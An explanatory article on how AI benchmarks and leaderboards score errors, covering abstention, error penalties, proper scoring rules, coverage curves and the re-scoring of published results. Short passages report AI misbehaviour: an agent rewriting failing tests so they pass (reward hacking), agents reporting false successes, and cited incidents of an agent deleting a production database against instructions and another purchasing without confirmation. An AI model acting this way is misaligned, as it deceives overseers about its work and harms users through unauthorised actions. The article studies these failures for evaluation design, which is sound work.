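# How AI evaluation metrics and leaderboard rankings treat different kinds of error

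## What a benchmark counts as an error

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers and companies give to artificial intelligence (AI) systems to compare them. Many current benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Others test agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor. A leaderboard is a table that ranks systems by their benchmark scores. Developers quote these rankings when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that, under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks are expected to help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

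A ranking is usually based on a single score that does not distinguish between most kinds of error. For example, a model that gives a false date and a model that admits it does not know the date can both receive no credit for the question.

### From a task to a ranking

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, to illustrate the parts of a benchmark. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and its task is to write a short answer to each problem. Its metric is exact match, which gives credit only for an answer that agrees with the one on file. A model's score is its average result over all the problems, and a leaderboard can rank models by that score.

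Evaluating an agent involves a few more parts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a "trial", since the same agent may pass on one run and fail on the next. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every tool call. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, for instance whether a booking exists in the airline's database. A grader is the logic that scores the transcript, the outcome or both. It can be ordinary code, another language model working from written criteria, or a person. Code is fast and gives the same result every time, but it tends to reject valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. Human experts set the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive.

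Most benchmarks use exact matching, one of the simplest ways to score an answer. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used it for at least part of the test and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 20.9% used softer matching that allows partial credit.

An error on a benchmark is whatever the grader marks as one, and graders can reject good answers or accept bad ones. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The grader marked the trial as a failure, although Anthropic thought the model had served the customer better than the expected solution would have. A model can also lose credit for putting a right answer in the wrong layout, since about a fifth of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review require a particular output format.

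After grading comes the metric. Suppose a test has *N* questions, and a system answers *C* of them correctly, answers *W* wrongly and declines the remaining *A*, so that *C* + *W* + *A* = *N*. A reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know", is an abstention. Then

- accuracy = *C*/*N*
- error rate = *W*/*N*
- abstention rate = *A*/*N*

Under accuracy, the share of the *N* questions that earn no credit is (*W* + *A*)/*N*. This combines wrong answers (*W*) and abstentions (*A*), so a reader who sees only the accuracy can't tell how many there were of each. Agents are usually scored by success rate, or pass rate, which is accuracy calculated over tasks instead of questions.

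### How failures differ

The distinction between *W* and *A* is the easiest one to see in published results. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking an open-source model for the birthday of co-author Adam Kalai and telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. On most leaderboards, abstaining on any of those attempts would have earned the same score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) surveys popular benchmarks and finds that the vast majority grade answers as simply right or wrong, and typically count abstentions as wrong.

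*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the paper of the same name, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead by two points and hides the fact that it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

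Wrong answers differ in severity, meaning how much harm they would do if someone relied on them. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and files a court ruling that the model made up, a client may lose the case. On a test of legal knowledge with exact-match grading, the invented ruling gets the same score as a real ruling with one wrong digit in the page reference. Kalai and colleagues make the same comparison using a made-up expansion of an acronym and a wrong capacity limit for an elevator.

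Agents' errors vary more in severity because agents take actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites two cases from real use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The paper notes that a success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files.

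Errors also differ in whether anyone can see them. A loud failure produces a visible sign, such as an error message, a refusal or a stated doubt. A silent failure looks like success to the user or to the system that monitors the agent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately produced both kinds by placing software between agents and their tools. In some trials a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a call, and the agent received an explicit error. In others the tool returned data of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of those with corrupted data. The second figure somewhat overstates how well they detected corruption, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable trials with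 no injected fault (some of those reports concerned real errors that the test environments produce by themselves).

Whether an error is silent depends on who is looking at it. A user has no way of checking the false birthdays above and so would not notice the errors, but a grader with the right answers on file would. This is one reason why a benchmark can count failures that would go unnoticed in ordinary use, and also why its count is little guide to how many of them a user would catch.

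Failures also differ in how consistently they occur. For example, two agents might both score 75% on 100 tasks. The first always passes the same 75 tasks and fails the other 25, while the second has a 75% chance of passing any task on each attempt. If each agent attempts every task three times, the first passes all three attempts on 75 tasks, but the second does so on only about 42, since 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. However, the second agent will succeed at least once on about 98 tasks, which is fine if somebody can tell the good attempts from the bad ones. The first agent's owner can learn which 25 tasks to keep away from it, but the second agent has no fixed set of tasks to avoid. A benchmark that runs each task only once can't distinguish between the two agents.

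The last difference is between an honest failure and a false success. Coding benchmarks commonly run a set of tests on the agent's program and count the task as solved if the tests pass. Suppose an agent cannot fix the program but can edit the test files. It can report that one test still fails, or it can rewrite that test so that it always passes. Rewriting the test is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the test or its grader instead of doing the task. Unless the grader checks the test files, the agent gets 0 for reporting the failure and 1 for rewriting the test.

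A false success can occur without tampering. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked"; a grader that reads only this message cannot verify that the reservation exists. In security work, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses 170 confirmed silent failures by AI agents. The agents often renamed variables or added length checks but left the dangerous call in place.

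A correct result can come from a broken process. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract data from technical datasheets, adopts the term "corrupt success" for this. The study planted 50 such failures, and a grader that checked only the extracted data flagged none of them. This follows from the definition, since a run counts as a corrupt success only if its output passes. A second check, on whether the agent had used its tools, caught all 50. However, the planted faults withheld exactly the tools this check looks for, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch silent failures in general.

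### Diagnostic failures

A diagnostic failure reveals that something went wrong and helps to show what or why. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the terms that engineers of dependable computer systems use for the chain of events behind a failure. A fault is the cause of the trouble, an error is the resulting bad state inside the system, and a failure is the point at which the service departs from what it should be. In benchmark work, "error" mostly means a wrong answer. Diagnosis works back from the failure to the fault, and how far it gets depends on the evidence the failure leaves. A bare message that "the request failed" makes the failure obvious but gives little help in finding the cause.

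The most useful description of an error also depends on who reads it. A user has to decide whether to rely on an output, so a sentence such as "I could not open the second file, so this total is incomplete" is more useful to them than a page of technical logs. A developer has to repair the system and wants the logs. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) lists a series of faults, with the signal each leaves in the record of a run and an estimate of how hard each should be to diagnose. A tool that returns an error is easy to describe, because the record of that tool call carries an error status. Kraishan adds that agent benchmarks give the same result for an agent that never noticed a fault and one that noticed it but found no way around it, although the two need different repairs.

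Evaluators also use failures for a third purpose, to check whether the comparison between systems is sound. The UK's AI Security Institute increasingly reads the transcripts of its tests as well as the pass rates, partly because bugs in the test setup sometimes stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise solve. In those cases, pass rates alone would understate what the agent can do. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a frontier model fails a task every time in many trials, the task is more likely to be broken than the model is to be incapable.

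### What plain accuracy keeps

| Difference | A pair of failures | What accuracy does with the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer or abstention | A false birthday; "I don't know" | Discards it: neither earns credit |
| Trivial or severe | A right figure in the wrong format; an invented court ruling | Discards it: neither earns credit |
| Loud or silent | A task that stops with an error message; a task finished wrongly on corrupted data | Discards it: neither earns credit |
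| Repeated or occasional | The same 25 tasks failed every time; any task failed one time in four | Discards it: both average 75% |
| Honest failure or false success | A program that fails its tests; a program that passes because the agent rewrote them | Records it backwards (0 and 1) unless the grader detects the tampering |

Accuracy separates the replies a grader accepts from all others. The five differences in the table concern those other replies, or replies the grader should not have accepted, so an accuracy score does not show them. Some of this information is easy to recover. A benchmark that stores its results question by question can publish error and abstention rates from the data it already has, and repeated trials will show which failures recur. Severity is harder to recover because someone has to judge it, and false successes go unnoticed until someone looks for them.

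### A simple number or a number that reflects consequences

There is a good case for keeping accuracy as the score, since anyone can compute and check it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, because otherwise a comparison may reflect differences in judging. That is easy with exact match but hard when grading by severity, because someone must decide how many misspelled names equal one false drug dose, and a hospital will decide differently from the makers of a quiz app. Kalai and colleagues, who want to change the scoring, concede that the value of a response is subjective and varies with context. A company that ranks badly can also always blame the weights.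 Benchmarks are quick and cheap enough to run many times while a model is in development, as Eriksson and colleagues note, and even Rabanser and colleagues, who criticise average success rates, grant that these rates give developers a clean target. Agreed practice on anything more elaborate is scarce. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent methods for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

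One argument for counting the consequences of errors is that people use rankings to choose systems they will rely on, and what they stand to lose depends on which failures occur as well as how many. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Accuracy measures at most the frequency. Rabanser and colleagues observe that aviation and nuclear power set explicit limits for rare catastrophic failures and do not let good average performance offset them.

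Scores also influence the systems they measure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise for benchmark results when they choose data, designs and training methods. If so, a scoring rule that gives a guessed birthday a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, but never rewards an honest "I don't know", will tend to produce models that guess. The International Network has a related worry that automatic grading itself pulls evaluators towards qualities that machines can score easily and away from those they set out to measure, which is a problem of construct validity.

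Both arguments seem correct but incomplete, and the first is weaker than it looks on neutrality. Accuracy also weights errors. It gives the same weight to every failure that the grader notices, and few people would choose those weights for a system that books their flights or checks their prescriptions. A penalty for wrong answers is also no harder to compute. Subtracting *L* points for each wrong answer gives a score of (*C* − *L* × *W*)/*N*, which is still a single number that anyone can check. The dispute is about how large *L* should be, and choosing accuracy means setting *L* to zero.

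## What different scoring rules reward, in theory

When *L* is zero, a system never loses by guessing. Suppose it has an answer with probability *p* of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading that answer earns 1 point with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected score (the average over many such questions) is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

When a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, answering never scores lower than abstaining, and it scores higher on average if the answer has any chance of being right. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. A model that picks a random date for each of 3,650 birthdays it doesn't know will, on average, score 10 points and make 3,640 false statements, while a model that abstains on all of them scores 0.

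Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a grader accepts at least one reply from a finite list and gives nothing for abstentions, then some reply has a positive chance of earning the point, whatever the test-taker believes about which replies the grader will accept. Abstaining therefore can't be the best choice. OpenAI's paper applies the argument to rankings with a hypothetical Model A that always signals its uncertainty correctly and a similar Model B that guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B scores higher once one of its guesses is right.

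The proof does not apply to every question. If a question has no acceptable answer, guessing and abstaining both score zero. On some tests, "I don't know" is the right answer, so guessing loses the point. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, which asks who probably planted a bomb when the only information given is that a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene.

The obvious replacements for accuracy have the opposite problem of rewarding systems for declining to answer. The error rate, *W*/*N*, is zero for a system that declines every question. The share of answered questions that are right, *C*/(*C* + *W*), is 100% for a system that answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest. A useful score has to count both right and wrong answers and weigh them against each other.

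### The price of a wrong answer

The error penalty *L* is that rate of exchange. An abstention still earns 0, but a wrong answer now costs *L* points, so the expected score of answering becomes

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*

This is above zero exactly when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, *t*. A system maximizes its expected score by answering when its chance of being right exceeds *t* and declining when it is lower. At *p* = *t*, both choices give the same expected score.

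| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty, *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), rises steeply as the threshold *t* approaches 1. Raising *t* from 0.9 to 0.99 increases *L* from 9 to 99.

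The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and had the designer weight the consequences of each decision in advance. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives the best rule for when such a machine should refuse to name a character. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states Chow's rule as abstaining when the expected loss from the best answer is greater than the loss from abstaining. Chow used losses where a benchmark uses points, but the rule is the same. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + *L*. Dividing both by 1 + *L* sets the loss from an error at 1 and the loss from an abstention at 1/(1 + *L*), which is 1 − *t*. The machine should therefore abstain when its chance of error exceeds 1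 − *t*, which means its chance of being right is below *t*.

Penalising errors is equivalent to giving credit for abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. An answer then earns *p* on average, so answering is better than abstaining when *p* > *t*, as before. Subtracting *t* from each score and then dividing by 1 − *t* converts these scores into penalty scores. A right answer still earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*), which is −*L*. The same conversion applies to every system's average, so the ranking doesn't change. Telling students that an error loses 3 points gives them the same incentive as telling them that a blank earns 75% credit. Kalai and colleagues used the credit wording in their experiment because they consider its incentives simpler to understand.

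*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, in which a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t* and an abstention earns 0. At *t* = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. These scores are the penalty scores multiplied by 1 − *t*, so the ranking is again the same.

The scales rank systems in the same order but space them differently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that, on the credit scale, a system's gain over declining every question is its coverage multiplied by (*r* − *t*), where *r* is the share of its answered questions that it gets right and *t* is the threshold. At *t* = 0.9, even a perfect system gains only 0.1, compared with 1 on the penalty scale. Two systems can therefore score almost the same on the credit scale and far apart on the penalty scale, even when both scales are applied to the same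 answers with the same threshold.

All of this describes the best policy for a system that knows its own *p*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the scoring rule provides an incentive but not that knowledge. A system might put its chance of being right at 90% on questions it gets right 60% of the time. At *L* = 3 it would answer, expecting to gain 0.6 points per question, but would lose 0.6 on average. In work on image classification, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are wrong. Experiments are needed to show whether language models adjust their answers to a stated penalty at all.

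### Two systems and a crossing point

Suppose two systems are given the same 1,000 tasks. System A attempts all of them and gets 950 right and 50 wrong. System B gets 900 right and 20 wrong, and declines 80.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *L* = 0 | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 950 | 50 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| System B | 900 | 20 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

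A leads by five points on accuracy and by two when an error cancels out a right answer. At *L* = 3, B leads by four. To find where the lead changes hands, set the two scores equal:

0.95 − 0.05*L* = 0.90 − 0.02*L*

The solution is *L*\* = 0.05/0.03, or about 1.67. In general,

*L*\* = (difference in accuracy)/(difference in error rate)

where both differences are A's figure minus B's. The matching threshold is *t*\* = *L*\*/(1 + *L*\*) = 0.625, and this number has a plain meaning. Suppose A and B give identical replies on the 920 tasks that B answers. Then A's additional 80 answers consist of 50 right and 30 wrong, which makes 62.5% of them right. A reader who thinks answers of that quality are worth having should prefer A, and a reader who would rather have had 80 admissions of ignorance should prefer B.

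If one system has both higher accuracy and a lower error rate than another, it leads at every *L*. Their order can reverse only if one system gets more questions right but also more wrong, and these two differences can be very unequal. For the two OpenAI models compared on SimpleQA in the previous section, *L*\* is only about 0.04, so almost any penalty reverses their order. On a leaderboard with dozens of systems, each pair with a crossing point has its own *L*\*, so the order may change many times as *L* rises.

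Very large penalties can also produce odd rankings. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything scores 0 whatever the penalty. A's score falls below zero once *L* passes 19, and B's once *L* passes 45, so at *L* = 50 the useless program outranks both. That ranking makes sense only if one error cancels out the benefit of fifty right answers.

Setting *L* therefore means choosing a ranking. Whoever sets it after seeing the results for A and B is choosing the winner. Even if they set it beforehand, without knowing which company will benefit, they are deciding how cautious a system must be to come first.

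### Scoring stated probabilities

With a single penalty, a system's confidence matters only in whether it falls above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule. If the threshold is 0.8, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96. A user whose own threshold is 0.95 would want to tell the two apart, since only 0.96 exceeds it.

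One remedy is to have the system state a probability with each answer and to score that probability. An honest probability has to score best on average, and not every formula ensures this. Let *q* be the stated probability that the answer is right, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the penalty is the distance between *q* and *y*. If the system's true chance of being right is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q* = 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which is smallest at *q* = 1. A system that minimized this penalty would claim certainty whenever its chance of being right was better than even.

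Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared distance (*q* − *y*)², so that lower is better. The statistician Johanna Ziegel, in her lecture slides on scoring rules, credits Brier with showing in 1950, for weather forecasts, that nobody can game it: Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, uses this as the reason for requiring a proper rule whenever forecasters are compared. Take the true chance of 0.7 again. The expected Brier score for a report of *q* is

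0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*²

If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, a system that reports 0.7 gets an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the system reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when the system honestly reports *p*.

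A penalty for wrong answers only requires a system to decide whether to answer, while a proper score such as the Brier score requires it to report its confidence on every question, including those it would otherwise decline, and to be accurate at every level of confidence. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, train models this way. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer applies a threshold only when the model goes into use. The same confidence reports can then be used with a threshold of 0.3 in a quiz app and 0.99 in a pharmacy.

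The Brier score averages over penalties, which is itself a choice about how heavily to penalize errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, and users' thresholds *t* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each user accepts an answer if its stated probability *q* is above their own *t*. If the answer is right, users with thresholds above *q* turn it down and each forgo 1 − *t*. If it is wrong, users with thresholds below *q* accept it and each lose *t*. Adding up these losses over all thresholds and doubling the total gives (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and *q*² for a wrong one, which is the Brier score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves the general result that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Half of its weight therefore falls on thresholds below 0.5 (an *L* under 1), and only a tenth on thresholds above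 0.9 (an *L* over 9).

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, penalizes a system by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. It puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 than the Brier score does. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence is about 4.6, twice the penalty at 90% confidence, whereas the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. Both rules reward honesty, but *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that they can rank the same forecasting methods differently because they weight the thresholds differently. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. Statisticians have also built versions with adjustable weights. *Weighted Brier Score*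 (2024) describes one that lets medical researchers put more weight on the thresholds that matter in the clinic, which makes the choice of *L* explicit again, as a range instead of a single value.

Proper scores also have a weakness in question-answering, because they reward accurate confidence even when the answer is wrong. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. Kalai and colleagues raise the same objection to calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence departs from the actual share of right answers. Che and colleagues address this by adding a separate reward for right answers. That reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so reporting confidence honestly is still the best strategy.

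Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, criticizes penalties for a different reason, that they don't account for where the rest of a model's probability goes. His example is a multiple-choice question that includes "I don't know" as an option. Two models each give the right answer a probability of 40%. One puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know". Burns subtracts the probability on wrong answers from the probability on the right one, then multiplies the result by the total probability not on "I don't know". The first model scores −0.19 and the second +0.12.

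The distinction is real, and anyone who relied on the first model would be at greater risk. But the formula is not a proper scoring rule, and Burns presents it as serving a different purpose. Suppose a model gives option C a 60% chance and option D 40%. Its expected score under Burns's formula is 0.04 if it reports those probabilities and 0.20 if it puts everything on C. Training on this score would therefore reward a model for exaggerating its confidence whenever it favored one option. The score also requires access to the model's probabilities for each option, which a plain text reply doesn't reveal.

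### Error against coverage

An evaluator can also avoid choosing a single *L* by publishing a curve. The evaluator sorts a system's answers from most to least confident and calculates the share of wrong answers among the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on up to all of them. The horizontal axis shows coverage, and the vertical axis shows wrong answers as a share of questions answered (the error rate is a share of all questions). A good system's curve stays low over a wide range of coverage before it rises.

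The curve suits people who can't say how large the penalty for an abstention should be. Franc and colleagues give the case where the harm from an error and the harm from an abstention are measured in different units. A clinic has this difficulty when it must weigh an injured patient against ten minutes of a doctor's time. It can instead set a ceiling on the share of answers that are wrong and look for the highest coverage beneath it, or set a minimum coverage and look for the fewest errors. Chow proposed a version of the second approach in 1957. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of policy as a fixed penalty does, which is to answer when the risk of error is below some cut-off and abstain when it is above. (For cases exactly at the cut-off, the system may have to answer some at random to meet the target.) The methods differ only in how a person states the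 requirement. Systems A and B above are single points on such a chart, A at 100% coverage with 5% of answers wrong and B at 92% coverage with 2.2% wrong, so a ceiling of 3% would allow B but not A.

Comparing systems by their curves may not produce a ranking. If one system's curve lies below another's at every level of coverage, that system wins at every *L*, provided both stop answering at their best point. But the curves can cross, for example when System C knows less than System D but is better at telling which of its answers are correct.

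| Coverage | Wrong answers given by System C | Wrong answers given by System D |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 questions | 5 (1%) | 15 (3%) |
| 1,000 of 1,000 questions | 200 (20%) | 120 (12%) |

C is the better choice for someone who needs only the safest half of the answers, and D for someone who needs an answer to everything. If each system can operate only at these two points, both do better at *L* = 0 by answering everything, and D scores 0.88 to C's 0.80. At *L* = 9, both do better by answering only half, and C scores 0.45 to D's 0.35. The reversal that *L*\* marked for A and B therefore appears here as a crossing of curves.

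Researchers often reduce the curve to the area beneath it, which again ranks systems in a single order. Franc and colleagues show that this area is the expected error share when coverage is picked at random, with every level equally likely. Hardly any product sets its coverage that way. The area gives the error share when a system answers 10% of questions as much weight as when it answers 90%, so the ranking of C and D depends on a choice of weights, as it does with a fixed *L*.

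Drawing a curve also requires a confidence score for every answer. If a system only answers or declines, the evaluator can plot only one point.

### Combining several tests

Most leaderboards cover more than one test, and the usual way to combine the results is to take the mean. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely cited ranking of openly available models that stopped updating in 2025, averaged six benchmarks in its last version, as Kalai and colleagues report. A mean win rate is the share of rival systems that a given system beats on each test, averaged over the tests. A worst-case ranking orders systems by their lowest score on any test.

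These methods can all disagree. In the following invented example, the last test measures how many dangerous prescriptions a system catches.

| | System E | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 | 80 | 82 |
| Coding | 98 | 80 | 82 |
| General knowledge | 79 | 80 | 82 |
| Dangerous doses caught | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| **Mean** | **81.5** | 80 | 79 |
| **Mean win rate** | 50% | 37.5% | **62.5%** |
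| **Worst case** | 50 | **80** | 70 |

E has the highest mean, 81.5, although it misses half of the dangerous doses. Its near-perfect scores in mathematics and coding more than offset that failure, and the mean alone doesn't reveal it. This can happen with any mean, because a point gained on one test cancels out a point lost on any other. That is reasonable for tests of similar skills, but it makes little sense for a hospital, where skill in algebra doesn't reduce the harm from a wrong dose.

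Because the mean win rate ignores margins, the tests don't need to share a scale. But this also means that E could miss every dangerous dose instead of half of them and keep its 50% win rate, since it already loses to both rivals on that test. The result also depends on which other models are in the table. Without F, E and G would tie with two wins each, though neither has changed.

A worst-case ranking exposes E's failure, but it makes the ranking depend on one test. If that test is small or its answer key has mistakes, the whole ranking becomes less reliable. A score of 70% on one test also may not be worse than 80% on another if the tests differ in difficulty. A compromise is to require a minimum score on the dangerous-dose test and rank the systems that pass by their mean. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and the choice affects which systems are ranked. A minimum of 75 leaves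 only F, while a minimum of 65 leaves F and G, with F ahead.

Penalties for wrong answers make it even harder to combine scores from different tests. Using the same penalty *L* on every test and averaging the results means assuming that a wrong answer is as harmful in a trivia quiz as in a pharmacy.

### Choosing the penalty

For a single use, the penalty can be calculated from the time the user loses. Suppose the user spends *a* minutes looking up the answer when the system declines, and *w* minutes putting things right after relying on a wrong answer. Answering is better when (1 − *p*)*w* < *a*, so the threshold is *t* = 1 − *a*/*w* and the penalty is *L* = *w*/*a* − 1. If a lookup takes 10 minutes and a mistake takes 100 to fix, *L* is 9. If the mistake takes only 15, *L* is 0.5. System A is the better choice for a user whose mistakes take 15 minutes to fix, and System B for one whose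 mistakes take 100.

The values of *a* and *w* depend on who is using the system, what they use it for, and whether anyone will catch the mistake, so theory can't determine them. General principles don't determine them either. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Every *L* greater than zero is consistent with that ranking.

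In practice, evaluators pick a value of *L* and justify it by the intended use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tests systems that answer questions from a company's own documents. It sets *L* at 4 on the grounds that such an assistant should answer when it is at least 80% confident and decline otherwise. That is a reasonable view of what a business would want, though the authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products they compare. A competitor's system came first at every penalty they tried from 1 to 9, so their choice of penalty did not decide the winner. Kalai and colleagues mention a recent "net score" that sets *L* at 1. They think this is arguably better than the usual zero, but they don't consider the 50% confidence threshold this implies right for every purpose.

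Using a single *L* also treats all errors on a test as equally bad. A scorer who wants a larger penalty for an invented court ruling than for a wrong page number has to set a separate penalty for each kind of error, and judge separately how large each should be.

An evaluator who would rather not make these judgements for everyone can publish accuracy and error rate, along with the penalties at which the ranking changes. For the two systems above, A leads when the penalty for an error is less than about 1.67 times the credit for a right answer, and B leads above that. For systems that state probabilities, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* similarly proposes averaging only over a plausible range of penalties, which for a pharmacy might mean thresholds from 0.95 to 0.999. The people who run the pharmacy would have to choose the range, but not agree on a single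 threshold within it.

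## Published results re-scored: how rankings change when errors cost something

Anyone who knows a system's accuracy and error rate can calculate its score at any penalty for errors without running the test again. But many leaderboards rank by accuracy alone and leave out the error rate.

### How popular benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks, which they chose by influence, starting from four well-known leaderboards. Two of these leaderboards combine existing tests. HELM Capabilities used five as of June 2025, and the Open LLM Leaderboard used six, with three tests appearing on both. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a single test that their makers wrote. SWE-bench tasks are repairs to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields.

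Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Some are multiple-choice exams without such an option. Omni-MATH compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, and SWE-bench gives the same zero to a faulty repair and to a reply that admits uncertainty. IFEval differs slightly because it tests whether a model follows instructions, such as writing more than 300 words without commas. The authors think a refusal could conceivably pass, but consider it unlikely. Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error, but its main measure is accuracy.

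The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations (confident false statements). A reply of "I don't know" could therefore get some credit but still score below an invented answer. Language-model graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which adds another incentive to bluff.

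Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the authors didn't draw it at random. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". But the survey is about the tests that get attention, so the choice is reasonable. Google reported results on three of the ten when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Stanford's 2025 AI Index used six. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, but they counted how graders match answers, which doesn't show how graders treat an abstention.

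### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 factual questions, many of them obscure. Its standard grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so published results can be re-scored with a penalty for errors. By OpenAI's published figures, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini score equally when the penalty is about 0.04 per incorrect answer. OpenAI rounds its figures to whole percentages, so the exact penalty could be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.06. Kalai and colleagues ran the same comparison and measured lower accuracy for both models, 20.6% for o4-mini and 16.0% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. By their figures, the models score equally at a penalty of about 0.08.

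| | *L* = 0 | *L* = 0.25 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.51 | −2.01 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.22 | 0.16 | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| A program that always declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

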